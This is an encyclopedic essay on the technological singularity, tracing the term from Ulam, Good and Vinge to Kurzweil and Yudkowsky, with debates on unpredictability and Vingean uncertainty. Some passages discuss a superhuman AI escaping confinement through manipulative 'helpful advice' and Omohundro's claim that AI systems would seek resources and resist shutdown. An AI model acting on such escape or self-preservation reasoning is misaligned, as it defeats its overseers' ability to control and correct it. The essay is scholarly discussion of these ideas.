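# Three Schools of Thought on the Technological Singularity

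## Where the word came from and how its meaning was divided in three

The technological singularity, often just "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, in most versions machine intelligence, changes human life so deeply that the time before it is a poor guide to the time after. Writers who use the word agree on little beyond that. Some mean the unpredictability thesis, which holds that nobody can foresee the future once minds smarter than ours shape it. Others mean accelerating change, in which technological advances speed up further advances, in the boldest version smoothly enough for forecasters to date future developments. Still others mean an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which minds able to improve minds soon far surpass human intelligence.

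The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly (as 1/x does at zero), and from physics, where the best-known example is the centre of a black hole. The three ideas did not originally share this name.

### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's book

The history of the term begins with a memoir of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician behind much of early computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and how it was changing the way people live. He wrote that these changes seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

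People have relied heavily on that one sentence. It follows a remark in which von Neumann worried that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Ulam put that remark in quotation marks but not the sentence about the singularity, and he did not say who chose the word. Ulam (1957) also warned the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft "in haste", though he still had time to correct it. Later retellings are more definite than Ulam's account. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012) attributes Ulam's words to von Neumann and adds a second definition, about progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Even Danaylov calls this definition "alleged", and nothing like it appears in Ulam's paragraph. The memoir supports only the claim that some time before 1957 von Neumann took part in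 a conversation about technological acceleration ending in a break in history. Ulam's account of that conversation does not mention thinking machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" (the quotation marks are his) would then occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

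Good's better-known version dates from 1965. It defines an "ultraintelligent machine", which later writers call a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and never described any of this as a singularity. The first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Danaylov quotes the passage but stops just before that condition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

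Vernor Vinge, a professor at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled realizing there that if anyone ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative push would soon stop coming from us, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in an opinion piece of about 900 words. The dictionary's editors have found no earlier printed use, and Vinge lists the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He complained partly as a novelist, because writers could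 no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

Ten years later he wrote the paper that most of the later discussion goes back to. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA symposium that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes:

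- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The Singularity was for him "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge had by then looked for precursors, and he distinguished his view from that of the first, von Neumann. He wrote that von Neumann was apparently "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview he treated their views as somewhat closer, crediting von Neumann with the idea that progress would make the situation unknowable, but said they differed on the cause. That is a generous reading of Ulam's sentence, which is about what could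 not continue, not what anyone could know.

The word "singularity" has misled people. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained it with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He also described it, with a smiley, as the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism.

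All three later meanings are already present in the 1993 paper. It opens with the acceleration of technological progress, and its thirty-year forecast rests largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. It takes the idea of a runaway from Good, who Vinge thought had captured its essence but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. It also describes a point beyond which extrapolation fails. Readers picked out one or another of these ideas and called it the Singularity. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, cited in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, the Singularity is credited to "Vernor and Vinge" and means a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, which requires no superhuman mind. In a passage from Ken MacLeod's 1996 novel *The Stone Canal*, the worry is artificial intelligence capable of improving itself, which is Good's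 idea under the name Vinge used.

The confusion was much the same outside fiction. Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford, kept a website called the Transhuman Page for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to take humanity past its biological limits). On its page *The Singularity*, he wrote that the term had "no clear definition". He wrote that it usually meant a future time of change too fast for us to imagine, in which humanity becomes posthumanity. He also cited a different definition from the Extropians, a transhumanist group, who used the term for the moment when technological development is at its fastest.

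To make the discussion more precise, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. The attempt only partly worked. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted back to him in *Singularity*, Hanson wrote that lots of people see "big fast change coming", but few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it. Many preferred to discuss their own versions of the singularity. Vinge (1998) likewise wrote in *Singularity* that discussions of his idea had "more often than not spread out to things quite different".

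The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a mass audience with his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The book's definition, which Danaylov reproduces, describes a future period, rather than a point in time, in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition is based on the pace of change and doesn't mention superhuman intelligence, although that is a large part of Kurzweil's thinking. Danaylov finds it "not entirely consistent with Vinge's original", but this understates the difference, since Kurzweil had come close to the idea that Vinge read in Ulam's memoir and set aside as normal progress.

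### Three schools, six claims

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, a review Sandberg wrote about a decade after that web page, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first noticing that the word covered three separate things. Bostrom, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators in 1998, called them Verticality (development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates a superhuman mind) and Unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, people would say there had been no singularity or that there had been one whose nature Vinge got wrong. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

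Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, coined the names that lasted. In a September 2007 blog post, he sorted Singularity talk into three schools and stated the thesis of each as both a modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007). He replaced Bostrom's "superintelligence" with the feedback loop that produces one. He called the unpredictability thesis the "Event Horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes.

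| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates Yudkowsky named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lives. But technological change feeds on itself and accelerates, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential. Forecasters can therefore predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive, artificial intelligence included. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, Alvin Toffler (with a question mark) |
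| Unpredictability thesis ("Event Horizon") | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future that results will differ in kind, beyond any list of amazing gadgets. | To know what a superhuman intelligence would do, you would have to be at least as smart. The future after its creation is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
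| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can make minds smarter than the smartest humans, the loop closes, because smarter minds are better at making minds smarter still. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress shifts from the speed of neurons to that of transistors and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

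Yudkowsky was annoyed at seeing the three schools "mashed up into Singularity paste". He thought their core claims supported one another, but he wanted to keep the schools separate because their strong claims tended to conflict. He also took part in the dispute, as the last row of the table shows, so the table is best read as one participant's view.

It fits Vinge least well. Danaylov would put him as much in the intelligence-explosion school as in the other, and the 1993 paper supports this, because the runaway makes the models fail. The strong claim in Vinge's row also goes further than some of his own statements. "Absolutely unpredictable" is Yudkowsky's phrase. In 1998 Vinge summarized his point by writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and the 2005 slides use "less knowable", which allows for some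 knowledge. The *Omni* piece, with its image of an impenetrable black hole, is closer to the strong claim.

Yudkowsky required a school to have premises that lead to a conclusion, not just a definition. He therefore excluded the Extropian sense, the moment of fastest development, because nothing seemed to follow from calling that moment the Singularity. He also described a "fourth meaning", which he said people reinvent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. In this meaning, some crazy nerds believe that an unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen, and it is all a geek religion. Such jokes date back to at least 1994, the year of a dictionary quotation from the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* that describes excited talk about the Singularity as the symptom of an illness.

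Sandberg, casting the net wider, counted nine meanings in the literature:

- **A. Accelerating change:** exponential or faster growth of technology, with economy and society in tow (Kurzweil, Smart).
- **B. Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the making of better technology (the computer scientist Gary Flake).
- **C. Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop (Good, Yudkowsky).
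- **D. Emergence of superintelligence:** the bare event, however it comes about.
- **E. Prediction horizon:** rapid change or superhuman minds put the future out of reach of present knowledge (Vinge).
- **F. Phase transition:** a shift to a new form of organisation, as when posthumans or machines succeed humanity (Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen).
- **G. Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection pays better and better but makes the whole less stable, until a crisis comes (Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West).
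- **H. Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the middle, where acceleration turns into slowing down (the Extropians, Theodore Modis).
- **I. Infinite progress:** some quantity reaches infinity at a definite date (few people, if any, believe this).

Sandberg found three major groupings in his list: A, E, and C leading to D. This is the same division Yudkowsky made. B is close to being the mechanism behind A. The rest are harder to fit into the three groups. Someone who holds H expects change to start slowing exactly when someone who holds A expects it to be fastest, so "singularity" is used for opposite forecasts. G has premises and a conclusion and would seem to pass Yudkowsky's test, though he did not discuss it. Sandberg added that any of these might be local (one system or small group pulls ahead) or global (the whole economy moves), and that writers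 who call the change fast mean anything from computer timescales to historical ones.

### Three growth curves

Meaning I has few adherents but has done disproportionate harm. Sandberg observed that the term leads people to assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Whether a growing quantity becomes infinite depends on how its growth rate varies with its size. Three cases cover most of what the schools discuss.

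Take a quantity $X$, say some measure of technological capability, that starts at 1 and is growing at 10% a year, compounded continuously.

In *exponential* growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant. For example, if $X' = 0.1X$ (where $X'$ is growth per year) and $X$ starts at 1, then $X = e^{0.1t}$ after $t$ years. Every doubling takes 6.9 years, so no date on the curve is special.

In *double exponential* growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the 10% rate rises by 10% a year, the solution is $X = \exp(e^{0.1t} - 1)$. The first doubling takes about 5.3 years, the second 3.4, and the third a little over 2.5. The curve becomes extremely steep, but X is finite at every date.

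The third case is growth proportional to the *square* of the quantity, $X' = 0.1X^2$. This happens when $X$ speeds up progress in two ways. For instance, doubling $X$ might double the number of researchers and also make each one's tools twice as good, so that progress comes four times as fast. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to $X$, so it is 10% a year when $X$ is 1 and 100% a year when $X$ is 10. The solution is $X = 1/(1 - 0.1t)$. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At year ten the curve reaches infinity, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*.

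| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Proportional to the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |

After five years the last two columns differ by about 5%, less than the error in most historical measurements, although only one of them ever reaches infinity, five years later.

Sandberg puts the first and third cases into one formula, $X' = gX^\varphi$. When the exponent $\varphi$ is 1, growth is exponential. With any exponent above 1, $X$ reaches infinity in finite time. At the 10% starting rate, this takes ten years with an exponent of 2 and a hundred years with an exponent of 1.1. Double exponential growth falls narrowly between the two cases. Multiplying the exponential growth rate by one plus the logarithm of $X$ produces it, but squaring that logarithm produces a finite-time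 singularity again.

Economists have encountered this too, and have mostly avoided it. Older models predicted that growth would peter out, so economists developed models in which growth produces its own technology. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, notes that the new models ironically tend to err the other way, towards growth that economists regard as unrealistic. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg reviews, ruled out every exponent except 1. An exponent above 1 makes knowledge infinite at some future date, and one below 1 implies that it was zero at some past date, both of which they considered impossible.

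Sandberg's reply seems right. The argument depends on one equation holding for all time, and no abstract model of an economy is supported well enough to justify assuming that. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which physicists take to mark where the theory stops applying. A growth curve that heads for infinity in year ten may still describe the first eight years well, and the date then means only that growth must be following a different pattern by year ten.

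So none of the three schools depends on the infinity. Vinge disclaimed it in his slides. Kurzweil considered faster curves in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec but, by Sandberg's account, stopped at the double exponential because he found infinite information too unlikely. In Yudkowsky's strong claim, the explosion runs into physical limits, and he did not insist that it follow a smooth curve before then.

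## The claim that superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable

Vinge came to the unpredictability thesis by writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee who gains superhuman abilities through a link to a computer. In a later reflection, reproduced on the wiki page *Vinge law*, he recalled that he had tried to extrapolate technology straightforwardly and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He wrote that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could. Much of the later argument is about whether people trying to predict a future with superhuman minds are more like Twain or the dog.

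### The argument in steps

Vinge never set the thesis out formally, but his 1993 paper, together with Yudkowsky's later summary of his view, yields an argument in four steps:

1. Technology will create minds smarter than any human.
2. Those minds will drive events.
3. To know what a mind will do, one has to be at least as smart as it is.
4. People therefore cannot know what will happen after such minds appear.

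Vinge would have been surprised if the first step came after 2030, but he also described how it might fail. *The Coming Technological Singularity* reports on a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, in which case the hardware of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off, and humanity would enter a golden age without further progress.

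By 1998 Vinge had proposed a different possible obstacle to the Singularity, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). It holds that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Software on a computer a million times as powerful as some baseline would then be only twice as effective as software on one a thousand times as powerful. Vinge offered the rule as an explanation analysts might give in 2050 if no superhuman mind had appeared, without claiming that it was true. He also wrote that if engineers began to build very large systems by non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train instead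 of writing out rule by rule, became the main method in much of artificial intelligence from about 2012 and fit that description fairly well.

Vinge based the second step on competition. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines or binding them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought neither would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years of their own time, they could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, which competition would favour.

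The third step has the least support in the paper. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an "opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future. Novelists' difficulty in writing believable stories is weak evidence about what anyone can know. Apart from this report, Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of humankind as other animals might have experienced it. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he answered, "I have only analogies to point to".

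### Fast minds and different minds

In Vinge's account, forecasting could fail because events move too fast to follow or because the minds behind them are too clever to predict. He did not always distinguish these two reasons, though he had the terms to do so.

Vinge used the term *weak superhumanity* for a mind that differs from ours only in speed. At a million times human speed, such a mind would get through about 2,700 years of thought in a day. *Strong superhumanity* meant more than greater speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight unless the dog's mind was rewired first.

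Faster change alone would reduce how many years ahead forecasters can see, but it would not make the future unpredictable. Suppose forecasters can see about twenty years ahead at today's pace. If change became ten times as fast, the same amount of progress would take two years, and at a thousand times as fast it would take about a week. Forecasters would see just as many inventions ahead as before but have far less time to prepare for them. If they could pause events for a while, they could catch up. But a pause would not help them predict a mind of a different kind, just as extra time would not help a dog foresee television.

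Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses would come from thinking about the strong kind. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allows, that they would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds connected by low-bandwidth channels. Correct or not, these are detailed claims about life beyond the wall, and somebody who took the fourth step literally could not make them.

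### The 1998 debate

Robin Hanson invited criticism of the concept and received thirteen written comments and a set of replies from Vinge. He then held an open discussion on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998. He had also invited Good and Gunther Stent, the biologist from whom Vinge took the idea of a golden age without progress, but neither was among the thirteen commenters.

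People who heard Vinge speak had usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. Vinge noted that this group most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, since it implies that we do not and could never know much about the world after the Singularity. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to steer events towards a good outcome, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. Bostrom thought that some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in a sphere growing at a large fraction of the speed of light, and if there were many competing minds, economics would explain some of their behaviour. He also proposed forecasting the future by asking what the people who build the first superintelligence will value, since they can influence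 what it wants and it will have the power to make the world conform to those wants.

This argument assumes that the makers install the values they intend, a weakness Bostrom himself mentioned. A mistake could produce a mind devoted to turning matter into park benches. Even if the makers installed the right values, he added, we might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter best serves them, or to imagine what living in that world would be like. So he claimed to know the general direction of the future, but much less about what it would contain.

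Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that humans would be to posthumans as goldfish are to humans. The comparison implies that no creature can understand those far more intelligent than itself, but Hanson thought understanding depended on crossing a threshold. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly. A creature with general language and abstract thought can understand almost any idea if it is explained in enough detail, and humans crossed that threshold long ago. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar point with computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can do far more than one with 4 kilobytes, but both are computers, unlike a wristwatch. He saw no reason to think that another step as large as the one from wristwatch to computer lay above us.

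Hanson and Sullivan have a good case against the idea that superhuman thoughts are incomprehensible in principle, but a weaker one against unpredictability. Sullivan claimed that a broad-minded human could understand anything a superhuman mind did, "given time and data", and a forecaster usually has neither. Understanding an invention once someone has explained it is also much easier than foreseeing it.

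The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a prediction is useful whenever it identifies some outcomes as more probable than others, even if it isn't certain. Before the American election of 1996, for example, most people could see that Bill Clinton would probably beat Bob Dole. Nielsen thought the laws of physics and mathematics gave the firmest predictions about superhuman minds. Such minds will almost certainly not send signals faster than light. They will not build a device that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists proved impossible in 1982 using only principles known since the 1920s. There are also computing problems that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently. People can go on discovering such limits, but the limits only rule things out, and Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies.

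In an open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney turned the animal comparison against Vinge. An insect doesn't understand people, he wrote, but it probably doesn't understand anything. He thought it fairer to ask whether an insect's simple model of the world works as well on people as on the rest of its surroundings, and often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and cockroaches and lice thrive around us. We might likewise predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding posthuman thought. But Finney's examples are species that have thrived among people. Many other species had models that worked well until people drained the marshes they lived in, which those models could not have predicted.

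In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's threshold, only intuitions, several of which rested on comparing superhuman minds to distributed computer systems. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human, with a vastly larger unconscious organization beneath it. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinary intuition. He retreated to the milder thesis that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, which he called "still very credible".

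Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for smart people who might otherwise think seriously about the subject. He agreed with Anders Sandberg that it cut off inquiry as an appeal to God's will does, and he asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used it that way. Vinge did not quite rebuke them, but he wrote that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

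On 7 September Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Hanson was right about how Vinge worked but less accurate about what he believed, since Vinge wrote in the same replies that "my intuition still makes me support the strong version of the unknowability claim". In an interview ten years later, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge still used the goldfish analogy and placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

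Hanson argued that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of technological progress would give our descendants a world we could hardly imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

Vinge based his argument on simulation. Natural selection tests designs in the world, which takes many generations. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such experiments even faster to bring a third regime, as different from ours as ours is from that of animals. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he saw two problems. Over the last hundred thousand years, progress had become far faster with no change in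 the speed of human brains. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

Finney answered that machine simulations would also be larger and more detailed than those in a human head, and that computers might not yet have done enough of the world's thinking to make a difference. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered and it kept growing at its present rate once it dominated the economy, the economy might double every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

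Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, doubted the second step of Vinge's argument. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, materials and the cooperation of companies and people, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If More was right, the world might stay fairly predictable for years even if superhuman minds were as inscrutable as Vinge feared.

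Hanson (1998) had stated the general form of his objection that July, in a message headed *Re: The Singularity*. He observed that forecasts always become harder the further ahead they reach, whatever the starting date. The claim that forecasting breaks down at one special date is much stronger. Hanson pictured the future as fading into fog. Defending Vinge's wall requires an argument that the fog suddenly thickens, and that argument depends on how fast superhuman minds would improve themselves and transform the world. The unpredictability thesis alone does not establish how fast that would happen.

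The debate ended in some exasperation. Yudkowsky, the most ardent believer of the thirteen, had answered the question of what life would be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. In a message that Hanson answered on 11 September, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model. Five days later Hanson gave up trying to focus on Vinge's concept, writing that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

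### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, like Vinge, once found it hard to see past the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, and he ended his first book, written in the 1980s, at that point. By the turn of the century he had changed his mind. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) conceded that human thought is severely limited because the brain has only a hundred trillion connections, but argued that we have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life after the Singularity.

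He supported this with the image of the black hole, which Vinge had used for the opposite purpose. No one has been inside a black hole, but physicists still draw conclusions about what black holes are like. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to a civilization he expected to perform $10^{60}$ calculations per second by 2099, compared with at most $10^{19}$ for a human brain. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) granted that it is difficult to see past the historical event horizon, but thought people could still use their intelligence to infer something about the world beyond it.

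This argument answers the strong claim that no sound inference about what follows the singularity is possible, since one such inference is enough to refute it. It does not show that Kurzweil's own forecasts are sound. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have a well-tested theory of gravity, but nobody has a comparable theory of what very intelligent minds will want. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that superhuman intelligences would use a trivial part of their power to look after people who chose to remain biological, because these intelligences would grow out of human civilization and revere their origins. That might turn out to be true, but it is an assumption about motives that the ability to reason abstractly does not justify.

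Kurzweil's second reply, which he thought more important, was that human understanding will grow because people will merge with their technology and become much smarter. Michael Lorrey had made a similar suggestion on the mailing list in 1998. He suggested that people's intelligence grows as they approach the Singularity, so they see further and the horizon recedes as fast as they approach it. On this view, each generation regards itself as ordinary humans and the Singularity as still to come.

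Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would see a horizon where others saw a singularity. He still preferred "singularity," partly because "horizon" implies that someone remains the same person throughout the change. One could call a child an enhanced four-celled embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong. If the comparison holds, the beings who understand the later world will be our successors in roughly the sense that adults are successors to embryos. Even if enhanced minds could eventually understand that world, this would not help anyone who has to forecast it now.

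### What a weak chess player can predict

The third step, that one must be at least as smart as a mind to know what it will do, is partly right, as chess shows. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. *Vingean uncertainty* explains that Deep Blue's programmers therefore could not foresee its exact moves once they had built it to play better than they did.

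The argument applies only where better play is possible. A superintelligence could do no better at noughts and crosses than an attentive child, who can play it perfectly. The argument also concerns only the prediction of every move. A beginner will still guess some of a chess champion's moves, such as taking a queen back after losing one.

The result of the game is much easier to predict. Suppose that a weak player faces an unseen opponent, either a champion or a device that picks legal moves at random, and that the position allows thirty legal moves. She has no idea which of them a champion would choose, so she gives each one chance in thirty. For the random device, one in thirty is exactly right. With some invented but reasonable figures for the result, her expectations look like this:

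| What she predicts | Champion | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 |
| Forty moves in a row (thirty choices each time) | about 1 in $10^{59}$ | about 1 in $10^{59}$ |
| The opponent beats her | 99% | 0.1% |

She is equally uncertain about both opponents' moves, but nearly certain that she will lose to the champion and beat the other. If she starts with even odds on which opponent she has, seeing a single move doesn't change them, because she gave it the same probability for both opponents. If she loses, the odds shift to 990 to 1 in favour of the champion, because she gave a loss a 99% probability against the champion and 0.1% against the other.

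The difference comes from what she knows about how the opponent chooses. A champion chooses moves in order to win, so the moves will probably lead to a win, whatever they are. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had written the criterion it used to choose them.

Yudkowsky calls this mixture of ignorance and confidence *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent becomes more intelligent, we become less able to predict its exact actions but more confident of the outcome it will bring about. The version of the article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, adds that this contradicts the claim that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. Although the concept is named after Vinge, Arbital's version rejects his strong claim, because it accepts the third step for actions but rejects it for outcomes.

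Chess makes this look easier than it would be in life, because a chess program acts in an extremely small world. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or say sharply what it can and cannot do there. In its example, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. If a superintelligence were acting in the world at large, there would be no wider setting in which we could be sure of its limits. Vinge's prisoner, with years to think for every few minutes of the masters' time, might escape in a way that the masters had never considered.

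A prediction of the outcome also leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the goal. The weak player can be sure that the champion will win but not which pieces will remain on the board. If she cared about one pawn, she could infer almost nothing about its chances from knowing who would win. Likewise, people living under a superintelligence could know its goal and still have almost no idea what would happen to them if the goal did not mention them.

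### Predictions from goals

Forecasters who reason this way need to know something about the goal, but sometimes a little is enough. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose we do not know. If it seemed extremely well designed, we could still infer that its builders were highly intelligent.

A more ambitious argument concerns subgoals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals. Energy, matter and money are useful for making paper clips, curing diseases or proving theorems. A system can do none of these once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever its goal. If he is right, we could predict that a superintelligence will try to acquire resources and preserve itself, even if we don't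 know its final goal. Bostrom's expanding sphere of colonization is a prediction of this sort, since almost any goal that can use more resources is a reason to collect those of other stars.

The argument applies to agents that consistently pursue goals that more resources would help them achieve, not to a mind that wants only a modest result and then stops. It also does not establish which resources a mind will seek. Nielsen compared superintelligences with bacteria, which dominate the Earth by some measures without competing with us for what we care about. Vinge added that such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could travel faster, though he feared that second- and third-rate superhumans would still be stuck in our neighbourhood.

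Vinge's account of strong superhumanity raises a deeper difficulty for predictions from goals. Self-preservation is a clear aim for an agent that remains one thing over time, but if minds routinely copy, merge and dissolve parts of themselves, it is much less clear what they would be preserving. A mind could care about its goal rather than itself, and so be willing to dissolve if its successors carried on its work, but a forecast based on this also assumes that the goal survives all the merging. Predictions from goals are therefore most reliable for superhuman minds that resemble a very good chess program and least reliable for the kind Vinge chiefly had in mind.

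### Trusting a smarter successor

A machine that designs a smarter machine also faces this problem. It cannot predict in detail what its successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument from chess programs to agents that build other agents or modify their own code. Such an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing what actions the successor will take.

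In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined how an AI could reason reliably about a smarter successor. The standard model of rational choice does not help, because it requires an agent to weigh the consequences of each option. These would include everything the successor later did, which the agent cannot predict in detail. Fallenstein and Soares instead studied agents that reason by formal proof. They did not expect real machines to base everything on proofs, but thought this was the best available model of reasoning abstractly about a mind.

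Imagine a machine that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of logic. It seems that the machine could approve the successor in two lines:

- The successor will do only what it has proved safe.
- Whatever it proves safe is safe.

The reasoning fails at the second line. To assert it, the machine must prove that everything provable in its own logical system is true, and a 1955 result by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Löb showed that if a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves the statement "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. If such a system could prove this statement for every P, it could prove it for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

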